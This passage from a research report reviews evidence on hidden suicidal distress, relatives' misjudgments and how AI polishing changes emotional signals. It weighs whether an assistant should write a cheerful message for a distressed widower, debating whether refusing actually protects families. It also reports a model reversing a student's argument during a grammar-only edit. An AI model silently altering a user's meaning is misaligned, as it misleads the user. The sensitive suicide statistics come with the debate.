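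These studies are a poor guide to the man who would rather not wake up. The Polish researchers excluded people with other major psychiatric conditions, and Ruan, Zhang and colleagues excluded people with severe ones. Transplant patients were in a slightly better mood on the evenings when they hid their worries, but we can't infer much from that about someone hiding suicidal thoughts.

The studies also mostly measured mood and satisfaction, which can miss an important harm of hiding worries. An injured woman whom Jeyathevan and colleagues interviewed told her husband she was totally okay when her hands hurt and there were things she couldn't do. She thought he was often frustrated because he didn't know how to help. The widower's daughter might not feel even that frustration. She could be in a good mood and happy with her father in a week when he badly needed her to visit.

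## How often families miss distress without any assistant involved

An assistant can hide the widower's distress from his daughter only if she would otherwise have noticed it, and she might well have missed it. By the broadest estimate, more than half of people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody. Relatives are also often wrong when they try to judge how lonely or suicidal someone is.

### How many people tell anyone

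That estimate comes from *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis by the Australian psychologist David Hallford and colleagues. They pooled 94 studies of people who had thought about suicide, planned it or attempted it, with more than a million participants in total. Only 45.9% had told another person. McBride and colleagues cite 50 to 60% as the share who tell someone, but the meta-analysis gives that range for those who tell nobody.

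The studies varied so much that the researchers calculated a new one could plausibly find any share from 12% to 82%. Excluding outliers left 33 studies, with almost the same average and a range of 36% to 56%. The average of just under half is a fair summary of the research, but the share in any particular group could be far from it.

Several surveys show that disclosure of distress depends heavily on the group studied. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen et al., 2018) used a Dutch health survey in which 719 adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel et al., 2024) surveyed 1,074 people who had ever had suicidal thoughts. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger et al., 2022) surveyed 513 Australians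 aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) studied 100 adolescents in hospital.

| Study | People with suicidal thoughts | Share who had told someone |
|---|---|---|
| Mérelle and colleagues | Dutch adults, past year | 52% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | American adults, ever | 76% |
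| Spears and colleagues | Americans aged 13 to 17, ever | 72% |
| McGillivray and colleagues | Young Australians in treatment, past year | 82% |
| Brausch and colleagues | Adolescents in hospital | 75% |

Part of the difference comes from how long people have had to tell someone. Someone who had suicidal thoughts at 20 and is now 50 has had thirty years to mention them. Hallford, in *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, reports that only an estimated 38% of people had told anyone about thoughts or behaviour from the past month. This lower figure is closer to the situation of a daughter who might help this week, because she needs to hear about what is happening now.

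The way researchers find participants also affects the figures. Adolescents in hospital may be there because somebody found out about their distress. Spears and colleagues advertised on Instagram for teenagers willing to answer questions about revealing suicidal thoughts, and the most secretive probably ignored the advertisement. They also left out 30 who had told everyone in their lives, and including them would raise the share who had told someone from 72% to about 77%. In the Dutch survey, 719 people said they had suicidal thoughts and 298 declined to answer the question. Any of those 298 who had such thoughts may well have kept them from others too.

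The rates also depend on who counts as "someone". Among the young Australians, 39% had not told their mental health professional, but more than half of those had told somebody else. People who tell someone often don't tell family. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, of participants who had ever had suicidal thoughts, about 30% had told a partner, 26% a friend, 16% a parent and 14% another relative. Grown children would count as "another relative", so at most one person in seven had told a son or daughter. The participants were 41 on average, and many would have had no grown child to tell, but the widower's daughter is still much less likely to hear than the headline figure of 76% suggests.

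### Who stays silent

In the Dutch survey, people with few social contacts were more likely to have told nobody about their suicidal thoughts. Each extra point on a social loneliness scale from 0 to 5 was associated with 29% higher odds of silence. People with more frequent thoughts or severe distress were less likely to stay silent. Marital status made no clear difference. The survey asked about seriously considering suicide, so it may have missed people who only wished not to wake up.

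Spears and colleagues found nearly the reverse among teenagers. Those who had told no relative or friend had more frequent suicidal thoughts than those who had told some people, and felt closer to the person they usually confided in. The researchers suggest that closeness may make a teenager feel more of a burden, or more anxious to protect the other person. If that also happens in adults, the widower might not tell his daughter even if they have a good relationship.

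In the American survey, neither age nor sex was linked to whether participants had told anyone. Black and Hispanic participants were less likely than white participants to have told someone, and people who had attempted suicide were more likely to have done so than people who hadn't. Participants also rated how helpful each person they told had been, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 5 (extremely helpful). Among relatives and friends, parents had the lowest average (3.52) and the most varied ratings. Psychologists averaged 4.31. Telling a relative gives them a chance to help, but they don't always manage to.

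### People who denied suicidal thoughts before they died

People don't always answer honestly when asked directly about suicidal thoughts. *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied having such thoughts in the week or month before.

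Other estimates are higher. Berman examined clinicians' records of 157 patients who died by suicide (*Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*). Two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those who denied them died within two days. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues combined 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment (*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, 2019).

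The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Obegi counted denials in the last week or month, while Berman used each patient's last recorded answer. McHugh and colleagues included assessments made long before the death. The studies that followed people forward lasted nine years on average, so a denial recorded eight years before a death may have been true at the time.

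In studies of psychiatric patients, 46% of those who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 22% in general practice, the armed forces and other settings outside psychiatry. The widower may never have seen a psychiatrist, so the lower figure probably fits him better. The same research is also a reason not to panic when somebody does speak up, because outside psychiatric settings only about 3 in 1,000 people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide during the studies.

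These studies mostly cover what people told clinicians and researchers, and families may hear more. Mérelle and colleagues cite an earlier study of adults who died by suicide, in which 73% had told someone they trusted that they were thinking about it. That study was done after the deaths, when a remark that had seemed unimportant might have taken on new meaning.

People also seem to admit more in writing than in speech. The meta-analysis by Hallford and colleagues found that people were less likely to disclose when speaking than when writing online. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi blames the way clinicians ask, because they tend to assess risk right away instead of asking what is causing so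 much pain.

The widower might likewise tell an assistant something he would deny to his daughter on the phone. If she asks how he is, he can say "not bad" and change the subject. Hallford recommends a clear question, such as whether the person is having thoughts of ending their life, but few daughters would ask that unless something had already worried them.

His draft could give her that reason to ring without mentioning suicide. Most of the patients in Berman's study had sleep problems and had withdrawn from other people, and those who denied suicidal thoughts had much the same symptoms and behaviour as those who admitted them. The widower writes that he isn't sleeping much and hasn't been out since Tuesday. These signs are weak, but they are a good enough reason to ring. Many people sleep badly and stay at home without being suicidal, and Berman studied only patients who had died.

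### Ageing parents who hide falls and illness

Older people also hide physical trouble, which can be easier to see than a low mood. Some of the people Ruan and colleagues interviewed, all over 80 and living alone, kept minor falls from their families. Parents who live with a child sometimes do the same. *I don't want to be a burden* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people aged 63 to 87 in the Chinese city of Changsha. An 82-year-old woman who lived with her son said of her children, "Sometimes when I fall, and it's not serious, I do not tell them."

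The wish not to be a burden led some older people to be more careful and others to keep quiet about their falls. Those who kept quiet wanted to spare their children worry or extra responsibilities, or to avoid criticism. The interviewer had expected participants to tell their families about falls as a matter of course.

Families who know about a fall can help prevent a worse one. After a man of 75 fell badly enough to bleed but didn't go to hospital, his daughter bought him a cane, which he disliked at first but later felt safer using. The study can't show how often families miss that chance because they don't know about a minor fall. It was small, and the researchers didn't interview the children, some of whom may have noticed a bruise or a limp and said nothing.

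Regular contact doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Psychological distress among parents with emigrant offspring* surveyed 218 Nepali parents and found that 18.8% were distressed. Nearly half heard from their child abroad every day, and most of the others every week. Distress affected 16.7% of parents in daily contact and 21.9% of those in weekly contact, a difference small enough to be chance. Distressed parents may call more often, which could hide a benefit of calling, and the researchers didn't ask what the children knew. Even so, a child can't take daily calls alone as a sign that a parent is well.

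Parents may leave out of these calls what their children most need to know. A third of the parents with two or more chronic illnesses were distressed, compared with an eighth of those with none. Yet one parent, who told interviewers that he kept calls "as normal as possible", left out his health problems.

A 75-year-old man with children in Australia and the United States complained that his son didn't always tell him when something was wrong. The son wanted to spare him worry, but "that makes me worry even more". The father could tell that his son was holding back. His children may have been able to tell when he was holding back too, in which case his silence spared them less worry than he hoped.

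### How accurately relatives judge

People can notice distress that nobody has told them about. To measure how well they do this, researchers ask a person and someone close to them to fill in the same questionnaire about that person's loneliness, then compare the answers. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier studies of this kind. *The validity of proxy-based data on loneliness in suicide research* (Niu, Jia and colleagues, 2018) compares answers for 242 older people in rural China, whose average age was 74. Two people answered about each of them, generally a close relative who lived with them and a friend, neighbour or more distant relative.

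If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a simple formula turns the correlation between the two sets of answers into something easier to picture:

share correctly placed = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

Here *r* is the correlation, and the result is the share of people in the lonelier half whom informants would also place there. Guessing would give 50%.

| Who judged whom | Correlation | Share correctly placed |
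|---|---|---|
| Partners | 0.66 | 73% |
| Parents, judging a child without a partner | 0.56 | 69% |
| Parents, judging a child with a partner | 0.43 | 64% |
| Friends, judging someone with a partner | 0.37 | 62% |
| Relatives and neighbours, judging older people in rural China | 0.31 | 60% |

Relatives judge loneliness better than chance, but even partners would misclassify about a quarter of the lonelier people. The widower has lost the partner who would probably have judged his loneliness most accurately. The earlier studies included no adult children judging a parent, and the Chinese study didn't report children's judgements separately.

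Studies disagree about whether family and friends underestimate or overestimate loneliness. Mund and colleagues report that parents and friends tend to underestimate it, while partners don't. Niu and colleagues found that informants in rural China overestimated older people's loneliness, rating it 11.0 on average on a scale from 6 to 24, while the older people rated their own at 9.8. This was probably due in part to the method, because the researchers used the answer that suggested more loneliness whenever the two informants disagreed. They also suggest that people who see an older person's social circle shrinking may assume more loneliness than there is.

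Informants in that study agreed least with the older people about whether the older people were unhappy being so withdrawn. They agreed more about whether the older people had others around them but not with them. A relative can more easily see that someone has few visitors than how much that person minds.

Relatives also miss many suicidal thoughts. In *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth*, researchers questioned young Latino people in the United States and their caregivers separately. About 24% of the young people reported thoughts of death, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the caregiver said there had been none. About 13% reported thoughts of killing themselves, and caregivers missed roughly six in ten of these cases. In 5.8% of the pairs, however, the caregiver reported thoughts of death that the young person denied, so a few caregivers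 may have noticed something their child wouldn't admit.

Parents did somewhat better in *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents*, a small study of a clinical sample, recognising 57% of the adolescents who reported being suicidal. These parents already knew that their child was unwell, while the widower's daughter may not know that her father is. Both studies are about children, and a parent who lives with a teenager sees far more of them than a daughter who gets a weekly text sees of her father.

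These findings don't show which cues relatives rely on. Mund and colleagues and Niu and colleagues compared overall ratings, so a relative might have based a judgement on a flat voice, a missed lunch, an unwashed shirt or a short message. We can't infer from their results how well the widower's daughter would judge him from his texts alone. She would probably be less accurate than someone who lived with him because she would have fewer cues, although people's greater openness in writing might make up for some of that.

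### What an edited message could take away

People who think the assistant should write the message as asked can draw some support from these results. If relatives miss most distress anyway, editing a message can't make things much worse. The effect depends on three quantities:

extra people missed = people in distress × share noticed from the plain message × share of those whom editing hides

The less often families notice distress in unedited messages, the fewer additional cases an assistant's editing can hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 fathers who have been low for months each write a plain message to their daughter. If 40 daughters would notice something wrong and an assistant's editing hides it from half of them, 20 more fathers go unnoticed. If only four daughters would notice, the same editing leaves two more fathers unnoticed.

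Critics can reply that the harm falls on families with few other ways to learn of the distress. A son who lives with his mother can see that she has stopped cooking, but a daughter abroad may have only a weekly message. If an assistant's cheerful rewrite removes the bad nights and the days indoors, the daughter may have no other reason to call that week. An average across all families would understate the harm to families like hers.

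The low rates of disclosure also come largely from people who say nothing at all, and an assistant can't remove anything from a message that nobody writes. The widower described his bad week. He may not have been willing to send that description, but if he was, his daughter was more likely to notice his distress than the average suggests, so she had more to lose from the edit.

The man who would rather not wake up told the assistant so but never put it in the draft, so the edit didn't remove it. His daughter would have read about the sleepless nights and the quiet house in the plain version, but to learn the rest, she would have had to ring, ask the right question and get an honest answer.

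## What AI editing removes from a message

In his draft, the widower gives his daughter three reasons to ring: he isn't sleeping much, he hasn't been out since Tuesday, and the house is very quiet. Whether the edited version keeps them depends on what he asks the assistant to do. Researchers have studied polishing, where the writer only wants better wording, and it seems to leave most of the evidence of distress in place. Requested reassurance, where the writer asks to sound better than he feels, would probably remove much more, but researchers don't appear to have studied it.

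### How the MEZZO study works

The most direct evidence on polishing comes from MEZZO, a set of tests Chen and Chen designed to find out how much a reader can still work out about the writer. Earlier research mostly counted changes to the text itself.

In their set-up, a person writes a message and a language model, the polisher, rewrites it in response to the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." A reader estimates the writer's state of mind from the original message and again from the polished one. The researchers compare both sets of estimates with scores they already have for the writers.

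The reader in Chen and Chen's study is also a program. They trained a separate language model for each kind of state, using other messages with known scores. As a check, they used a general-purpose model without this training to rate each message.

The messages about distress came from *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (Buechel, Buffone and colleagues, 2018). Participants read a news article, rated how well eight words, such as "worried", "upset" and "troubled", described their feelings, and then wrote a short reaction. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) explains that these distress scores are the writers' own, so Chen and Chen aren't quite right to describe them as the consensus of human readers. The writers' own scores suit the widower's case better, since his daughter needs to know how he feels, whatever impression his message gives.

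*Retention* is how well the reader judges the writer's state from the polished message, as a share of how well it does from the original:

retention = (correlation between estimates and true scores, polished messages) ÷ (same correlation, original messages)

The correlation for distress was 0.584 with the original messages and 0.503 after Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had polished them. The polished messages therefore retained 86% of the original correlation (0.503 ÷ 0.584).

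By the bell-curve formula used earlier for relatives' judgements of loneliness, the reader would correctly identify only about 70% of the more distressed half of writers, even from their original messages. From the polished messages, it would identify about 67%.

### Distress survives better than hostility

Chen and Chen tested four polishers. They also translated each message into German and back, which rewords it without trying to improve it. The table shows the results for distress and for toxicity, their measure of how hostile a comment is.

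| Method | Share of text changed | Distress retained | Toxicity retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 101% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 98% | 90% |
| Translation into German and back | 21% | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 86% | 42% |

A retention figure above 100% means the reader did slightly better with the polished messages, which could easily be chance. For distress, only Llama-3.1-8B caused a loss that chance probably can't explain, and its retention could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 98%.

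AI editing probably removes more hostility because people often express it through profanity and repeated punctuation, which an editor is expected to clean up. Llama-3.1-8B deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. A sentence like "I felt sick when I read this" is already good prose, so an AI editor has less reason to change it.

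How much distress remains also depends on what the user asks for. When Chen and Chen asked Llama-3.1-8B to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation, it kept all of the distress signal. When they asked for a more professional message, it changed 63% of the text and kept 78% of the signal. When they asked it to preserve exactly how angry, polite, sarcastic or distressed the writer sounded, it still changed 37% of the text and kept 82% of the signal, no better than with the ordinary request. Qwen3-14B followed the same instruction by changing almost nothing.

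These results are mildly reassuring for a man who wants his spelling corrected, but the test for distress used only 372 essays, and all four polishers were fairly small models that anyone can download. The essays were also very different from a message home. Participants were writing about their reaction to an upsetting article they had just read, so many of them presumably named their feelings. The widower's draft contains no emotion words, and his daughter would have to infer his mood from the sleepless nights, the days indoors and the clipped sentences. A polisher that keeps every "sad" and "worried" in a news essay could still drop the mention of Tuesday from his draft.

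### Whether a reader can learn to allow for editing

Chen and Chen distinguish a *shift* from a *collapse*. If an assistant made everybody sound two points calmer on a ten-point scale, that would be a shift, and a daughter who knew about it could correct for the two points. If the assistant turned both a calm message and a desperate one into "Having a quiet week", that would be a collapse, and knowing about the editing wouldn't help her tell them apart.

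To separate the two, they trained a new reader on polished messages and tested it on other polished messages. Whatever it recovered counted as shift, and they treated the rest as collapse:

share recovered = (retrained reader − original reader, both on polished text) ÷ (original reader on original text − original reader on polished text)

For toxicity under Llama-3.1-8B, retraining raised the correlation from 0.345 to 0.533, compared with 0.830 for the original messages. The new reader therefore recovered 39% of the lost correlation (0.188 of 0.485). In one pair of comments, the original reader scored a mildly dismissive remark at 0.33 for toxicity and an openly hostile one at 0.93. After polishing, it scored them at 0.04 and 0.01, reversing their order.

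For distress, retraining recovered nothing. The correlation was 0.503 before and 0.496 after. This suggests that the little that polishing removed was permanently lost, but the evidence is much weaker than for toxicity, because there was so little to recover and the researchers trained each reader only once. Retraining can also make a reader worse by chance, as it did with messages about strong emotions that had been translated into German and back, where the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.680.

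Chen and Chen also told the general-purpose model that an AI had polished the message, and asked it to judge what the original writer felt. This didn't improve its estimates of distress. Their correlation with the writers' scores was 0.455 for the original messages, 0.430 for the polished ones, and 0.390 for the polished ones with the warning. A human reader might make better use of the warning.

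### Why polished messages can sound more distressed

Llama-3.1-8B made the writers sound more distressed on average. The reader's estimates rose by 0.61 standard deviations for the calmest fifth of writers and by 0.27 for the most distressed fifth, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a third of a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how widely the writers' scores vary.) Retention doesn't capture the rise, because it depends only on whether the reader ranks the writers in the right order.

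A likely reason is that language models add emotional words. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The models also received comments from a human expert. Their revisions used roughly twice as much emotional language, both positive and negative.

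The models also changed the argument, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A version of Claude, asked for a grammar edit, reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Chen and Chen's grammar requests did much less damage, possibly because their models had no expert comments to act on. But someone who asks for a spelling check should still read the result before sending it.

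If polishing affects family messages in the same way, some daughters will ring fathers who are fine. That is inconvenient, but less serious than failing to notice that a father is struggling. In the invented example at the start of this report, polishing had the opposite effect and made a lonely house sound restful. Both could happen, since a model that adds feeling to an essay about a disaster might also add warmth to a note about a quiet week.

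### Larger models and the writer's own voice

The MEZZO polishers were small, but *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested three leading commercial models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rewrote 300 personal stories from sources such as Reddit and recorded oral histories. When asked simply to improve a story, the models made emotional words 14% more common on average, first-person pronouns 9% less common and contractions 31% less common.

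One of the writers had just been through a break-up and had few other friends. GPT-5.4 changed "I'm absolutely broken" in the original to "I am absolutely broken". A reader would still know that the writer was in pain, but the edited sentence is stiffer and sounds a little less like someone writing in the middle of it.

The models also made the writer sound more distant from the events. They used more phrases such as "looking back" and fewer such as "I walked" or "I saw", and they cut words like "because". In a message home, such edits could turn "I haven't been out since Tuesday", which describes a continuing problem, into "Looking back, it's been a quiet week", which suggests that the problem is over and the writer has accepted it.

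Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. This limited additions more than removals. The rise in emotional words shrank by more than half, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%.

The result about personal style may matter most to a relative. A program tried to match each rewritten story to its original among the 300, using measures such as word length and patterns of letters. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites but only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, where guessing would give 0.3%. A human reader would immediately recognize most of these stories by their subject matter. Still, the daughter has read years of her father's messages and may notice when this one is shorter or flatter than usual. If an assistant rewrites his messages every week, his good and bad weeks may come to look alike. Neither MEZZO nor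 van Nuenen measured this, because no reader in either study knew the writer.

Someone who used an assistant only in bad weeks would give themselves away more easily than someone who always used one, because their style would suddenly change. Sophie Rottenberg's mother noticed that her daughter's note didn't sound like her, but didn't learn why until months later.

### Links between wording and personality

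AI editing may also make a writer's more lasting traits slightly harder to detect. In *Secret Keepers* (2024), Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini rewrite texts by people whose personality, empathy, moral values, age, gender or politics they already knew. Programs that guessed these traits from the wording did slightly worse on average after the rewriting, but few of them did significantly worse.

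A larger study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), again found that accuracy fell by an average of about six points on a scale from 0 to 100. For personality, the programs scored 65.8 with the original texts and 60.2 with the rewritten ones, while guessing scored 51.4. Rewriting therefore removed about two-fifths of the programs' advantage over chance for personality, and most of it for age.

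Sourati and colleagues then looked at particular links between words and traits. The link between a writer's gender and their use of negative emotional words largely disappeared. Some of the other losses were small. Extraverts used slightly more pronouns, and this correlation fell only from 0.064 in the original texts to 0.055 after rewriting. The researchers count the link as lost because the second figure was no longer statistically significant.

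The trait closest to distress is neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood. People high in neuroticism use more negative emotional words, and this correlation was about the same after rewriting (0.199) as before (0.190). This fits the MEZZO result that much of the evidence of distress remains after polishing.

The study's introduction gives a stronger warning that more uniform writing could make it harder to detect people who express depression or suicidal thoughts. The worry is reasonable, but the researchers didn't test it. None of their texts came with a measure of depression or suicidal thoughts, and the one result close to the subject suggests the opposite.

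*Secret Keepers* also found that rewriting did less harm to the programs' guesses about empathy when they were given all of a person's essays, which for some participants meant many, than when they were given one at a time. A daughter who has many messages from her father might likewise miss less than a stranger who reads only one, provided that his distress lasts long enough to show up in several of them.

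### Whether recipients suspect AI

A daughter who suspected that an assistant had written her father's message might ring to hear how he really was. Most people don't seem to suspect this. In the experiment by Zhu and Molnar described at the start of this report, people who heard nothing about AI judged the sender of an email as though they knew a human had written it. People who knew AI had written the email judged the sender more harshly. Even those who learned that AI might have written it judged the sender more like the first group than the second.

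That could have been because AI was still new to many of them, so the researchers ran a second experiment seven months later with 654 other American adults. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports the same result. The new scenarios included text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, which are closer to family life than job applications. People who heard nothing about AI assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer.

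Using AI didn't make people more suspicious of others. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar writes that heavy users, light users and people who never used it all tended to assume a person had written the message. So the daughter may well use AI to polish her own emails every day without wondering whether her father does the same.

The experiments are limited because their scenarios were imaginary and, in the AI conditions, an assistant had written the whole message, whereas the widower starts from his own draft. More importantly, the participants had never read anything else by the sender. Someone whose father never uses dashes might become suspicious of a text with three. On the other hand, a light edit would leave fewer clues than the messages in these experiments, and a daughter may badly want to believe that her father is well, whereas Zhu and Molnar's participants had little at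 stake.

### What requested reassurance could do

None of these studies involved asking a model to make an unhappy person sound fine. An invented example shows why that could differ from polishing a message.

Imagine 2,000 weekly messages from parents to their children. In 5% of the weeks, or 100, the parent is in crisis. Without any editing, the message sounds off in 60% of the crisis weeks and in 10% of the other 1,900, because people also write oddly when they are busy or have a cold. The child then receives 60 off-sounding messages from parents in crisis and 190 from parents who aren't:

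chance of crisis, given an off-sounding message = 60 ÷ (60 + 190) = 24%

Now suppose every parent asks an assistant to make the message reassuring, and the edited message sounds off in only 15% of crisis weeks and 5% of other weeks. Parents in crisis then send 15 off-sounding messages and the rest send 95, so the chance that an off-sounding message comes from a parent in crisis falls to 15 ÷ 110, or about 14%.

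In the table's third case, polishing makes everyone sound somewhat more emotional, as Llama-3.1-8B did. The message then sounds off in 65% of crisis weeks and 25% of other weeks.

| Invented case | Crises that produce an off-sounding message | Chance of crisis if the message sounds off | Chance of crisis if it sounds fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 60 of 100 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Requested reassurance | 15 of 100 | 14% | 4.5% |
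| Polishing that adds emotion | 65 of 100 | 12% | 2.4% |

An off-sounding message means about the same in the two edited cases, but the consequences for families are very different. With emotional polishing, children call many parents who are well, but they still get a warning from most parents who aren't. Requested reassurance removes the warning in 45 crises that would otherwise have produced one.

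The last column shows that editing also makes reassuring messages less informative, a harm that is easier to overlook. A child who had received no message would put the chance of a crisis at 5%. An unedited message that sounds fine lowers that estimate to 2.3%. After requested reassurance, a message that sounds fine lowers it only to 4.5%, so the child learns almost nothing from it. But children who don't suspect editing will take as much comfort from that message as from an unedited one.

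Parents might ask the assistant for reassuring messages only in crisis weeks and write their own the rest of the time. Then the 15 off-sounding messages from parents in crisis would arrive along with 190 off-sounding messages from parents who are well, and the chance that an off-sounding message comes from a parent in crisis would drop to about 7%.

These figures compare the assistant's version with an honest message, which favors the critics, because many of these parents would have written something cheerful themselves. If their own attempts sounded wrong in 30% of crisis weeks, they would have hidden 30 of the 45 lost warnings without help, and the assistant would be responsible for the other 15. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of compliance is about how many warnings are lost because of the assistant, which nobody seems to have measured.

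### The missing experiment

Some research does involve human readers, but under conditions very different from the widower's. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through a chain of 100 AI relays, each asked to share the important parts with the next. Readers found the results more polished and credible than the originals, but the emotional texts moved them less. Strong negative feelings faded most. This is the opposite of what Chen and Chen found, probably because the models were summarising repeatedly and feelings may not have counted as important parts. The effect could matter to a daughter who reads her father's messages as summaries on her phone, though those messages would pass through only one or two models.

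A better test would recruit several hundred pairs of parents and adult children who live apart. Each week for a month or two, the parent would privately fill in a questionnaire about mood and loneliness. The parent would also write an honest account of the week and, unaided, a cheerful version. An assistant would then rewrite the honest account twice, once to polish it and once to make it cheerful.

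The researchers would randomly choose which of the four versions the child received. The child would estimate how the parent was doing and say whether the message made them want to call. Comparing these estimates with the parent's questionnaire would give retention for each version, with a real relative as the reader. The researchers would also count how many bad weeks and how many good weeks prompted a call, because a single correlation can't show whether editing causes missed crises or false alarms.

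The most useful comparison would be between the cheerful messages parents write themselves and those the assistant writes. If children saw through their parents' versions much more often, the assistant would be hiding something parents can't hide by themselves. If children did equally badly with both, an assistant's refusal to write "all well" would protect very few families. And if they could tell little even from the honest account, which is possible given how often relatives misjudge loneliness, editing would remove little that they would have noticed.

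It would be worth giving the same messages to strangers to find out how much knowing the writer helps. Some of the children could also be told halfway through that an assistant might have written what they were reading. Chen and Chen's general-purpose model got no better at judging distress when it was told about the editing, but a daughter who knows about it can, unlike the model, phone her parent.

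The experiment would have to exclude the man who would rather not wake up. If researchers found that answer in his questionnaire, they would need to make sure he got help, and they couldn't send his daughter a cheerful message to test whether she noticed his distress. They could study parents who are lonely or low, with everyone's consent and a clinician on hand, but they would learn less about the families at greatest risk.

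## Whether confiding in a chatbot replaces telling someone

The widower told the assistant, but not his daughter, that he would rather not wake up. If he would otherwise have told her, confiding in the assistant replaced telling her. If he would have told nobody, he has now put the thought into words, which might make it easier to tell her later. Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, her daughter would have let more slip to the people around her, while Freedenthal points out that people kept such things to themselves long before chatbots existed. Many people who confide in chatbots say they do it to spare others, but nobody seems to have measured how many of them would otherwise have told someone.

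### Why people confide in a chatbot

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, studied why people confide in chatbots. They collected more than 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities and used a program to pick out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They read 230 posts closely and listed themes, from what led people to a chatbot to what they wished it had done differently. One person feared that opening up would drive others away. Another used AI to sort out their thoughts before raising them with a therapist. The themes overlapped, and researchers who labelled the same posts separately had fairly low agreement.

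They then turned the themes into a survey of 202 American adults. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In the same year, they had also had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, needed emergency or inpatient care, or had symptoms of a diagnosed mental health condition. About half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts. Participants could choose more than one reason for turning to AI.

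| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional help | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

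Not wanting to be a burden was also the reason people most often called their most important, though only 17.8% did so. At least 45 of the 126 people who gave this reason did not say they lacked anyone to trust, so they may well have had someone to tell. This reason is worded more mildly than perceived burdensomeness, since someone can avoid worrying a busy friend without believing the friend would be better off without them.

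Of these users, 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, so lack of treatment doesn't explain most of this use. But people in treatment don't necessarily tell their therapist everything. Sophie and many of the young Australians surveyed by McGillivray and colleagues didn't. People can also fear telling a professional for practical reasons. One participant in the American survey cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that going into hospital would leave nobody to watch him.

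### Using a chatbot instead of people, or as well

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked people whether AI replaced some support they would otherwise have sought from another person or a professional. Of those in treatment, 56% agreed, compared with 81% of those who weren't. People in treatment agreed more strongly that AI supplemented the support they got from others. Someone can ask a chatbot about a panic attack at 2 a.m. and still tell a therapist about it later that week.

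About 33 participants (16.3%) used AI as their only mental health support. Seven in ten of them had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year, compared with just under half of the other participants. A chatbot comes closest to being a sole confidant in this group, and replacement would matter most here, but the survey can't show whether these people gave up other support or never had any.

People who used AI as a substitute were more likely to say that it had acted like a human therapist (a correlation of 0.30) or encouraged them to keep talking to it (0.19). These links are modest and could run in either direction. Sophie asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist, so people who already want a substitute may prompt this behaviour themselves.

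Purohit and Heuer (2026) held interviews of about an hour each for *A Conditional Companion* with 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. One man talked to ChatGPT every day while his father had cancer, because he didn't want to burden his father with his own worries. He had also kept things from his therapist that he felt able to tell ChatGPT. A woman said she had friends but didn't want to lean on them. Both apparently had someone to tell, but neither account shows that they would have done so without a chatbot.

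When another man described his worries about work, the chatbot asked whether he had spoken to anyone else about them, and later whether he could talk to his manager. One woman wished ChatGPT could tell her therapist what she was really thinking, so that the therapist would know sooner how she felt.

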